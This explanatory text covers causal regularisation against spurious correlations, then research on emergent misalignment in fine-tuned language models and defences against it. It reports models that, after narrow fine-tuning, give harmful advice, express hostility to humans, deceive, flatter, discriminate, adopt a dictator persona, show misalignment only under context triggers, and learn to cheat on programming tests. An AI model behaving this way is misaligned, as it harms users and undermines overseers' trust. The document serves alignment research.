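The task may also have left little room for improvement. None of the inputs is an effect of the infrared reading, which is the outcome, so least squares could not mistake an effect for a cause. A test in which some inputs were effects of the outcome would have been harder for least squares and more informative about the new method.

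### Penalties based on estimated causes

Without a second environment, a researcher can use Bahadori and colleagues' weighted lasso, which multiplies each input's penalty by c, a classifier's estimate of the probability that the input is not a cause. For uncorrelated inputs with a variance of 1 and unlimited data, a penalty of q per example lowers each positive coefficient by qc/2, but not below zero. With q = 2, an apparent effect of 1 shrinks to 0.9 if c is 0.1 and to 0.1 if c is 0.9. If the classifier swaps the two probabilities, the model keeps most of the false effect and little of the real one.

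Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, avoid dividing inputs into causes and non-causes. Their method requires labels for certain attributes of the training examples, such as the rotation of a digit, and an altered copy of each example in which the attribute is different. They first estimate how much changing the attribute would change the true label. They then train a classifier with a penalty on

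- (change in the prediction when the attribute changes − estimated effect on the label)²

An attribute with no effect should therefore leave the prediction unchanged, while one with a moderate effect may change it moderately. In a simplified linear version, the penalty on an attribute's coefficients is inversely proportional to its estimated effect, so an attribute with an estimated effect of 0.05 receives ten times the penalty of one with 0.5. Kumar and colleagues prove that, even with inexact estimates, this version favours the correct classifier as long as the estimated effects of the real causes exceed those of the spurious attributes by a large enough factor.

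The estimates are least accurate when the correlation is strongest. The researchers used made-up sentences, images of the digits 3 and 4, and real tweets, and varied how often a spurious attribute agreed with the label or with a cause of the label. An agreement of 50% means no correlation. The true effect was zero in the first three rows of the table. The researchers also expected it to be zero in the last row, where the attribute was the race of a tweet's author.

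| Data | Estimated effect at 50% agreement | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, confounder recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Sentences, confounder hidden | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Digits | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Tweets | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

If the estimate is 0.70, the penalty pushes the classifier to change its predicted probability by 70 percentage points when an irrelevant attribute changes. The penalty can then help only if ordinary training would have made the prediction depend on that attribute even more. On the digits and tweets, the classifier nevertheless relied less on the spurious attribute than classifiers trained with competing methods, and was about as accurate as most of them. On the sentences with a hidden confounder, a method based on correlations that are stable across environments produced a classifier that relied even less on the spurious attribute but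 was also less accurate. Kumar and colleagues give no guarantee for data in which the label causes the features.

*Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026) estimates the causal structure from the training data themselves. An algorithm tests which variables remain associated after accounting for others, and draws a graph of their possible causal relations. A penalty then discourages a medical prediction model from relying on any input that has no arrow to the outcome in this graph.

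The method keeps inputs that share a hidden cause with the outcome, because these improve predictions. If the algorithm correctly recognised that social status confounds the link between red wine and heart attacks, the method wouldn't penalise wine. So even a correct graph doesn't ensure that the model reliably predicts the effects of interventions. If the algorithm overlooks a real cause, the penalty reduces that cause's influence on the predictions.

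Bhasker and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients. Two inputs caused the outcome, one was a symptom of it, one was noise and one was a shortcut that predicted the outcome in training but not in the test. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of predicted cases that are real. An unregularised neural network scored 0.99 in training and 0.81 in the test. With the penalty, the network scored 0.89 and 0.81, so the gap narrowed only because the training score fell. The penalised network did rely more on the two causes, whereas logistic regression and a conventionally regularised network relied most on the shortcut and the symptom.

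In another simulation, the researchers predicted high blood pressure from 100 records. A strong penalty made the two real causes the most important inputs, but the F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.70 for conventional regularisation. A weaker penalty raised the score to 0.67 by letting the model use other inputs. The researchers also predicted deaths in hospital for 500 real patients, with competitive accuracy. Nobody knows the true causal graph for those patients, so that test can't show whether the model used the right inputs.

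### Why the direction of causation matters

A researcher may know that some attribute should not affect a prediction and still choose the wrong penalty. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model counterfactually invariant if changing the attribute would not change its prediction for an example. They derive conditions that such a model must meet in ordinary data, because nobody can observe the same example, such as a review, both with and without the attribute. These conditions depend on whether the label causes the features or the reverse.

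In film reviews, the reviewer's rating influences the text, so the label causes the features. Suppose 80% of comedies but only 40% of horror films receive a good rating. A model that predicts every rating correctly, without using the genre, will predict "good" for 80% of the comedies and 40% of the horror films. A penalty on the difference between genres would penalise this model even though it makes no mistakes. The penalty should instead compare genres only among reviews with the same rating, where this model's predictions don't differ.

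The opposite holds when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, because the text then influences the label. Suppose that half of book reviews and half of other reviews are well written, and that readers mark a review as helpful if it is well written or concerns a book. Suppose also that book reviews are positive and all others are negative. Sentiment predicts helpfulness in this case but doesn't affect it. A model that uses only writing quality makes the same predictions, on average, for positive and negative reviews. Among helpful reviews, however, its predictions differ by sentiment, because half of the positive reviews and all of the negative ones are well written. A penalty that compares reviews with the same label would therefore penalise this model even though it ignores sentiment.

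The second rule applies when a common cause links the attribute and the label. If they are linked because some examples are more likely than others to enter the data, comparing examples with the same label may again be correct. The researcher therefore has to know both the direction of causation and how the data arose. The attribute, or a good substitute for it, must also be recorded for every training example, but a second environment isn't necessary.

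Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by training the language model BERT on Amazon reviews of clothes, shoes and jewellery. In one experiment, they marked the words "the" and "a" to carry information about an attribute that correlated with the rating. Changing the marks altered the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of cases with the correct penalty and 2.8% with the wrong one. The wrong penalty reached 2.8% only when it was strong enough to reduce accuracy.

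They then used sentiment as the attribute and swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. The correct penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap, both when the text caused the label and when the label caused the text. In the second case, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive than no penalty did. When they changed the strength of the correlation in the test data, models with the correct penalty kept more of their accuracy. Without a penalty, accuracy fell below chance in one of the new settings.

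They also used MultiNLI, which has misleading negation words. Its annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. The penalty that compares predictions within each label greatly improved accuracy on the worst group and reduced average accuracy only a little. The other penalty did not improve on ordinary training.

Even the correct penalty checks only a necessary condition, so a model may meet it on average and still change its prediction for individual examples. Veitch and colleagues also assume that the attribute is statistically independent of the parts of the text it does not influence. If a common cause links them, the penalty discards useful information.

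### Augmentation that leaves the outcome unchanged

Data augmentation can put similar knowledge into the training examples. A rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a researcher can rotate the training images at random and keep their labels. Akbar and colleagues treat such a change as a mild intervention on the inputs. If the change affects features that carry a false association, it weakens that association.

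In the earlier example with two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the causal coefficients are (1, 0), but a hidden cause makes least squares find (1, 1). Suppose a researcher knows that the second input has no effect and adds random noise of variance s² to it. The coefficients become

- first input: 1
- second input: 1/(1 + s²)

With s² = 9, the false coefficient falls to 0.1 and the real one doesn't change. Ridge with its best penalty could only produce 0.5 for both. The noise again works like a ridge penalty, but only on the input the researcher chose. If the researcher chose the first input by mistake, the real coefficient would fall to 0.1 and the false one would stay at 1.

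Akbar and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with unlimited data, augmentation that leaves the true outcome unchanged never makes the causal estimate worse. It improves the estimate only if it changes features involved in the confounding. They therefore advise using such augmentation generously, since at worst it acts as ordinary regularisation. They leave augmentation that changes the outcome to future work.

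They also propose a stronger version that records which random change each example received and penalises predictions that vary with it. This acts like augmentation with 1 + 1/α times the original variance, where α is the weight on the ordinary prediction error. With s² = 1 and α = 0.1, the false coefficient in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.08.

In their simulations, augmentation reduced the causal error, and the stronger version reduced it further. But the models had 32 inputs, and the researchers varied the data along all 31 directions that did not affect the outcome. Those directions determine the causal coefficients except for their common scale, and few practical problems come with so much prior knowledge.

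Akbar and colleagues also used the optical device with the light sensor, adding noise to its pixels with a tenth of their natural variances and covariances. This improved on ordinary training, and the stronger version did better than all the other methods they compared, including those of Janzing and of Kania and Wit. But the pixels affect the sensor, so this noise changes the outcome. In a linear model, it divides every coefficient by 1.1. Part of the improvement may therefore come from ordinary shrinkage, which requires no knowledge of which features are irrelevant.

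Their third experiment used coloured digits, where the colour predicted the label in training but the correlation was reversed in the test data. Small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position considerably improved accuracy, and the stronger version with cross-validation had the best result overall.

### A rare association in one environment

None of the experiments in this section tested an association that occurs in a few examples from a single environment, but the formulas suggest what would happen. Suppose 1% of the patients in the second hospital take a harmless supplement and stay five days longer than the model would otherwise predict, because the ward that hands it out has an infection problem. Nobody in the first hospital takes it.

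The two-environment methods would not correct the false effect. With the other coefficients held fixed, the average squared supplement input rises from 0 in one hospital to 0.01 in the other, and the average product of that input and the unexplained days rises from 0 to 0.05. Dividing the second increase by the first gives b* = 5. Pooled least squares gives the same value, so γ makes no difference. Anchor regression also gives 5, because that coefficient makes the average error equal in both hospitals.

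The result can be even worse if patients in both hospitals take the supplement but only those in the second stay longer. The table shows the estimated effect in days.

| Share taking it, first hospital | Share taking it, second hospital | Pooled least squares | Limit of the two-environment methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 5 | 5 |
| 1% | 2% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2% | 1% | 1.7 | −5 |

The second causal condition fails here because the hidden cause that accompanies the supplement exists in only one hospital. If some patients in both hospitals take the supplement, fitting each hospital separately would give effects of 0 and 5, and an analyst would see that the association is unstable, but subtracting the environments hides this.

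The penalties based on causal knowledge depend on how much can be learned from a few cases. With equal numbers of patients in the two hospitals, the supplement appears in 0.5% of the records. At q = 0.02, Bahadori and colleagues' penalty would reduce the estimate from 5 days to 3.2 if the classifier gave a 90% probability that the supplement is not a cause, but only to 4.8 if it gave 10%. The tests behind Adaptive-CaRe might find no link in so few cases, and the method would then penalise the supplement even if it had a real effect. Kumar and colleagues' method would have to estimate the effect from the same few patients.

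The penalties for counterfactual invariance would also be based on few comparisons when an attribute is rare. Veitch and colleagues calculate them separately for each small batch of training examples. If an attribute occurs in 1% of examples, about 72% of batches of 32 contain no examples with that attribute. This problem did not arise in their tests on clothing reviews because they balanced the attribute or drew it at random.

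A researcher who already knew that the supplement was harmless could use augmentation to remove the association. In the second hospital's records, they could mark another 9% of patients, chosen at random, as taking it. Only a tenth of the marked patients would then have the five extra days, so their average extra stay would fall to half a day. But if the supplement did prolong the stay, the same change would hide 90% of the harm.

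## Why can a few odd fine-tuning examples change a language model's behaviour everywhere?

In the hospital model, a false effect of the supplement changes the predictions only for patients who take it. A false conclusion in a language model can have much wider effects. In one experiment, training on about two hundred bird names changed a model's answers about inventions and geography, although the training data contained nothing on either subject.

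### What fine-tuning adds to a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous collection of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of prompts and desired answers. Both stages usually minimise cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with p = 0.5 contributes 0.69 and one with p = 0.001 contributes 6.9, so training acts most strongly on answers the model was very unlikely to give.

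Most experiments on this subject use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how many independent changes it can make to a layer. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) points out that fine-tuning data are a tiny fraction of the text a language model trains on, and that better generalisation therefore depends on drawing out representations the model already has.

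Fine-tuning examples can be very unusual compared with the pretraining text and still closely resemble one another. If every prompt asks for the name of a bird and every answer is a name no longer in use, no example has high leverage within the fine-tuning set, so a search for outliers there finds nothing. The set also has no prompts on other subjects, so it gives no evidence about whether the model should answer those in an old-fashioned way too.

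### Old names for birds

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples whose answers were bird names used in the 19th century but no longer used today. They used LoRA and went through the data three times. On unrelated questions, the model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

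Other harmless data had similar effects. A model trained on the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia answered as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Another model was trained on personal details that were each innocuous but together matched the biography of a notorious dictator, and it took on his persona.

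Betley and colleagues call this weird generalisation. They repeated selected experiments on open models, so the effect is not peculiar to GPT-4.1. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) independently reproduced the German result on Qwen3-14B. The training data contained city names and no nationalist text, but the fine-tuned model expressed German nationalism and referred to the imperial and Nazi periods without being asked.

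### From faulty code to general misalignment

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and others reported in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful advice or expressed hostility to humans when asked about subjects unrelated to programming. A control model fine-tuned on secure code did not.

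The size of the effect depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the often-quoted rate of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the original researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions those researchers had fixed in advance. Even the lower rate was a surprise at the time. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

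Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found misalignment again, with the largest increase, 23 percentage points, on a test of deception. They also trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of either secure or insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences, and another language model scored the completions for alignment. Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code in both runs. Three more showed a significant difference in one run.

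The two consistent models were among the largest, with 671 and 235 billion parameters. Across 13 models, size and misalignment had a correlation of 0.67, but this figure uses an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has not published. The correlation also depends largely on the few models above 200 billion parameters.

### Which models and which data

Insecure code is one of the weaker triggers of misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became significantly misaligned. They suggest this is because bad medical advice is closer in meaning to the test's questions about safety and harm, which would also make the result less surprising.

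Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, guard against this overlap by removing every test question on the subject of the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of data each and measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. For each behaviour they calculated

- shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

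If a model misbehaved in 10% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 37% afterwards, the shift would be 0.27/0.9, or 0.3. The table shows the average shift over all behaviours and data sets. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Average shift | Change in general ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
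| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

For 12 of the 13 data sets, the researchers also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. These control models barely shifted, so the change came from the content of the answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

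Size made no clear difference here, but all eight models are well below the 200 billion parameters above which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects. The two studies agree about insecure code. In the eight smaller models, it produced no misaligned answers, on average, to the original eight questions, but it did increase discrimination, which those questions alone would not have revealed.

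Some of the differences between models may have little to do with their character. Ministral-3-14B also lost general ability, so part of its high score may come from incompetence. For Qwen3.8-27B, LoRA could change the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers, which may explain why fine-tuning had almost no effect. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs.

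Small details of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a handful of good examples could undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length. After the lengths were evened out, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The paper describes emergent misalignment as much more brittle than earlier work implied. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models in which under 1% of answers were misaligned, though this was still about ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

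### Two rules that fit the same examples

An earlier puzzle, Hindsight Neglect, shows the basic difficulty without any fine-tuning. It was a winning entry in a contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. A prompt presents ten bets and correctly says whether each was a good decision. In all ten, people who took a good bet won and people who took a bad one lost. The last question describes somebody who took a bet with a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5, and won. This was a bad decision, because the bet loses 46.70 dollars on average.

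Two rules fit all ten examples. One judges a bet by its average result, and the other by whether the person won. Small models answered at random, apparently because they could apply neither rule. Many larger ones did worse than chance because they had learned the second rule. GPT-4 did well, so greater ability doesn't always make a model more likely to learn the wrong rule.

The bird names also fit two rules. A model could answer in a 19th-century way about everything, or only about birds. Betley and colleagues explain the outcome in Bayesian terms. Suppose a modern speaker would give an archaic bird name once in a hundred times and a 19th-century speaker would always give one. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of the 19th-century speaker by 100. Five examples multiply them by ten billion, so an ordinary modern assistant is soon no longer a plausible explanation of the data.

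A speaker who uses 19th-century language only for birds would give the same answers as one who uses it for everything, so no number of bird names changes the odds between the narrow rule and the broad trait. The outcome therefore depends on how plausible each was before fine-tuning. The pretraining text contains many 19th-century speakers but, presumably, nobody who becomes one only when naming birds. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model therefore has a much better developed representation of the broad trait, and that a short fine-tuning run does not move it far from the representations it already has. They describe these ideas as speculation after the fact, and say that they have no general theory for predicting what a new data set will do.

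### Why the broad trait can be cheaper

Linear arithmetic shows how such a preference could arise. Suppose fine-tuning can make answers more archaic through two weights. The weight u affects every subject, while v affects only birds. Because pretraining has already developed the broad trait, one unit of u changes the answers s times as much as one unit of v:

- change on birds = su + v
- change on other subjects = su

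The training data only require the change on birds to be, say, 1. If training picks the solution with the smallest u² + v², the change on other subjects is s²/(s² + 1). At s = 1 this is a half, just as ridge regression splits a weight evenly between two identical inputs. At s = 3 it is 0.9, so nearly all of the change spreads to other subjects. The squared norm of this last solution is 0.1, compared with 1 for a rule that changes only birds (u = 0, v = 1).

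A ridge penalty would not help in this example. It shrinks u and v by the same factor, so the archaic style becomes weaker on all subjects but still spreads in the same proportion. Real models seem to behave similarly. According to *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), the rates at which a model shows a trained trait inside and outside the training domain follow a straight line, once both are converted to positions on a normal curve. Neither LoRA nor weight decay, which is a ridge-type penalty, changed this relationship much.

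Some direct evidence suggests that the broad traits exist before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the original models' internal activations on test questions predicted how aligned the answers to those questions would be after fine-tuning. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that different misaligned models converge on similar internal representations of misalignment. In the model trained on Israeli dishes, Betley and colleagues found increased activity in features related to Israel in general, not to Israeli food.

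The changed behaviour spreads unevenly, however. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which is strongest for prompts whose internal representations lie close to those of the training data. The original models showed almost no such pattern. However, prompts that allow more freedom in the answer might both lie closer to the training data and give more room for misbehaviour, which would confound the result. The researchers could rule this out as the whole explanation for insecure code, but for their three sets of bad advice, the more open-ended prompts did tend to lie closer to the training data.

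### Forcing a model to learn the narrow rule

If the broad trait is easier to learn, a model that has learned only the narrow rule should need larger weights to fit the training examples equally well. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) reports a test of this prediction. The researchers fine-tuned a 48-layer model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

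The researchers found it difficult to train a model to give bad medical advice without making it generally misaligned. They mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. General misalignment fell to zero only when they cut the bad advice to about a twelfth of the data, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

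Researchers trained a model to give bad advice only on medicine by adding a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's answer probabilities depart from the original model's. They calculated the penalty only on subjects other than medicine. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to general questions. The model can therefore learn this narrow rule, although it doesn't do so under ordinary fine-tuning.

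The researchers then compared a narrow and a general version of the same model. They did this for rank-1 and rank-32 LoRA additions, and for a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the activations at one layer.

- They rescaled the trained weights to different sizes and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general version reached a lower loss, and typically did so with smaller weights.
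- They replaced part of the trained weights with random noise. The narrow version's loss rose faster at every noise level.
- They removed the KL penalty from a narrow version and continued the training. It became generally misaligned.

The first result, the narrow version's higher loss, is weaker evidence than it looks. Training found the narrow version under an extra constraint, which can raise the lowest attainable loss but not lower it, so we would expect a higher loss even if the broad trait had no special status. Removing the penalty is a better test, because the model could then have kept the narrow version if it was a good solution in its own right.

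It is also not obvious why being generally misaligned should help a model give bad medical advice. In the discussion of the results, one of the researchers tentatively suggested that a narrow rule has to recognise medical questions, and that rare failures to do so can add a lot to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a generally misaligned model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 every time, for a loss of 0.51. A narrowly misaligned one might give it 0.65 on 95% of the questions but only 0.001 on the 5% it fails to recognise as medical. Its average loss would be 0.75, even though it does better on almost every question. Another participant objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. Nobody in the discussion had measured how often they fail to.

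### Whether "overfitting" is the right word

Statistical overfitting shows up as a higher error on new data from the same source than on the training data, and these experiments give little sign of that. Schreiber and Goldstein's models saw each training example only once, so every training step used new examples. In the medical experiment, the researchers held back some questions on the topics they used for training and all the questions on some other medical topics. They saw no notable difference between the two groups in how often the model gave the bad advice it had been trained to give.

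Memorising a few examples can instead keep a model from drawing the broad conclusion. The same researchers produced a narrowly misaligned model by training many times over on a tiny number of examples, about four for a rank-1 addition and 15 to 25 for rank 32. These models gave bad medical advice much less often and sometimes answered entirely in Mandarin, but they usually did not become misaligned on other subjects. In image classifiers, by contrast, rare patterns caused harm because the networks had memorised them.

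Schreiber and Goldstein prefer the word "overtrained". They saved copies of each model while training it on insecure code, and looked for the last copy that was not yet significantly more misaligned than the control. By then the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so most of the misalignment came from training that added little to the task. The word fits insecure code better than medical advice, where misalignment appeared after the models had learned 39% of the task. Misalignment may also begin before the difference becomes statistically significant, so it may start earlier than these figures suggest.

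The comparison with confounding is closer in one respect, because more data of the same kind cannot reveal the error in either case. A confounded regression predicts held-out data well. So does a model that has learned the wrong broad trait, because that trait and the narrow rule give the same answers about birds.

But fine-tuning data can mislead a model without a hidden common cause. In the wine example, unlimited data lead to a definite wrong answer, a + g, because social status affects both drinking and heart attacks. In the bird data, the researchers chose the prompts and wrote the answers. Even unlimited data of this kind give no definite answer about other subjects, because the two rules differ only when the subject of the prompt changes, and it never does. *Generalization Analogies* similarly attributes many earlier failures of fine-tuned models to data that underspecified the desired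 behaviour, rather than to spurious correlations, which cannot easily explain them. The data did not distinguish, for instance, between following instructions and imitating an agreeable person.

Underspecification does not explain every case either. The model learned the broad trait even when five-sixths of the training data were good advice on other subjects, which contradicted that trait. The bad medical advice also had something like a common cause, since GPT-4o had written it in response to a single instruction that asked for subtly misaligned answers. One reader of the results found it unsurprising that a model would learn the content of such a short instruction more easily than a conditional rule. However, the instruction had also asked for the misalignment to be narrow.

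Some of these broad inferences are reasonable guesses about who wrote the text. A historian who found a list of 208 archaic bird names would date it to the 19th century and expect its writer to know of 38 US states. But a model is wrong to answer 38 when a user today asks how many states there are. The inference from Israeli dishes to partisan politics is much weaker, because a list of dishes could as easily come from a restaurant guide.

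An inference that looks reasonable in hindsight may also have been hard to predict. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly been surprised by how models generalise, and that their predictions still rely on rules of thumb from earlier experiments. Someone who wants a model to use old names for birds but give modern answers to everything else cannot count on it to infer that limit from the bird names, and has to build the limit into the training in some other way.

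## What keeps a language model from drawing too broad a conclusion?

Developers can try to limit how broadly a model generalises by keeping it close to its starting point while it learns the task, or by changing what the training examples imply, for instance by adding an instruction that accounts for the odd answers. Both approaches reduce broad misalignment in tests, but they can weaken what the developer wanted the model to learn. Misbehaviour that disappears from ordinary tests often returns when a prompt resembles the training data.

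### Penalties on change

The simplest penalty applies to the weights. If w₀ stands for the original weights and w for the fine-tuned ones, training minimises

- cross-entropy + λ × sum of (w − w₀)²

This is ridge regression, except that it pulls the weights toward the original model instead of toward zero. It therefore weakens the change without narrowing it, as in the two-weight bird example. Stopping the training early also limits how far the weights move. Schreiber and Goldstein favour early stopping because it works on closed models and doesn't require changing the data, but the protection varied between models under adversarial prompts. An early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as its control trained on secure code, while an early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained model.

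A penalty on outputs lets the weights move as long as the model's answers stay similar. It uses the KL divergence, as in the medical experiment. For each token this is

- sum over all possible tokens of p × ln(p/p₀)

where p is the fine-tuned model's probability and p₀ the original model's. It is zero when the two models agree. Training then minimises cross-entropy plus λ times the average divergence. If the original model gave a desired token a probability of 0.001, the best compromise is 0.97 at λ = 0.1 but only 0.18 at λ = 1. If the original probability was 0.1, the compromise at λ = 1 is 0.48. The penalty therefore holds back most strongly the answers that the original model found least likely.

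*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compares this penalty with several other methods. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, using 5,400 examples of each. Another language model then scored the answers to general questions and to new questions from the training domain. A good method should remove misalignment from the general answers but preserve the trained behaviour in its own domain, since a method that removed both would simply have blocked learning.

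The table shows averages over the four data sets for the smaller model. The penalty on activations adds the squared distance between the two models' internal activations to the loss. The last two rows are for a method described below.

| Method | Misaligned general answers | Incoherent general answers | Trained behaviour in its own domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
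| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Penalty on activations | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| 5% ordinary examples, random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% ordinary examples, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty removed most of the general misalignment, but also almost half of the trained behaviour. The penalty on activations did nothing useful at the strength the researchers chose. Each figure comes from a single run per data set, so small differences mean little.

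Kaczér and colleagues calculated the KL penalty on the fine-tuning examples themselves, where it directly opposes what the model is meant to learn from them. In the medical experiment, the penalty applied only to other subjects. In the two-weight example, adding ten times the squared change on other subjects to the quantity being minimised lowers that change from 0.9 to 0.09, while the bird answers still change fully.

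The KL penalty can also stop a model from learning harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues created algebra problems in which the operator symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from about zero to between 30% and 38%, but with the KL penalty it stayed at about zero. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the score was slightly higher with the penalty than without it (45% against 42%).

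Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, object that tests of this kind make any method that limits generalisation indiscriminately look better than it is. They therefore used training data with a wanted and an unwanted trait, both of which could spread. One data set contained reckless advice on extreme sports, translated into French, and the aim was for the model to answer in French everywhere without becoming misaligned. A KL penalty on neutral prompts discourages both changes. Across nine such set-ups, it gave the worst overall trade-off of the methods they compared, even though they picked the best of three penalty strengths for each set-up.

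### Mixing in ordinary examples

Adding ordinary questions with good answers to the fine-tuning data gives the model direct evidence about other subjects. Kaczér and colleagues found that adding 5% was enough to remove most of the general misalignment without weakening the trained behaviour. When the added examples were chosen at random, however, adding more of them made the answers to general questions less coherent.

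They improved on this by choosing examples that misaligned models find especially hard to predict. Each candidate receives the score

- (loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model)/(loss under the aligned model + a small constant)

The misaligned models had not trained on the data set under test. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals. The researchers removed these because they made general answers less coherent. The method then transferred well. Examples chosen with models trained on bad legal, medical and security advice also protected a model trained on insecure code.

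These results look better than those of the earlier medical experiment, in which a model became generally misaligned even though five-sixths of its data were good advice on other subjects. The two studies used different models and ordinary data, and nobody has compared them directly. Part of the reason their results differ may be that a model can look safe on general questions and still have learned the broad trait.

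In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. These answers went beyond poisonous recipes, so the model had learned a broad trait but showed it only when the prompt related to fish.

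GPT-4o was also trained on insecure code mixed with good answers to ordinary requests. Even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the training data, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when it was asked to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% after training on 20% insecure code and 25.0% after training on 90%. Training on good answers after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 good answers, the rate with the Python format was 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without that format.

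Mai and Kaczér (2026) describe this in *ContextLift* as a spurious correlation. In the mixed data, the context of the fine-tuning domain appears only with misaligned answers, just as nearly all the cows in an earlier example stood on grass. Their remedy is data augmentation. They copy half of the added safety examples and insert a sentence from a random fine-tuning prompt into each copy, leaving the good answer unchanged. The context now occurs with both kinds of answer, so it no longer identifies the misaligned ones. The method requires no labels or knowledge of the domain.

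### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the answers in the training examples unchanged and adds an instruction that calls for the unwanted behaviour. The developer trains the model on these examples and removes the instruction when the model goes into use. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to arithmetic problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model afterwards answered other questions in English, often in capitals, though it capitalised less than after ordinary fine-tuning. When the instruction was to capitalise instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training data contained no English answers in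 capitals and no Spanish answers without them.

They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three data sets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another showed cheating on tasks, and the third only expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, and the models kept the narrow behaviour. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to 3%.

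Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used more specific instructions in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. For example, to prevent a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, they asked for code that passes the given tests and fails on everything else. The method reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings without much loss of ability. The instructions that produced the behaviour most reliably before training were also the best at preventing it.

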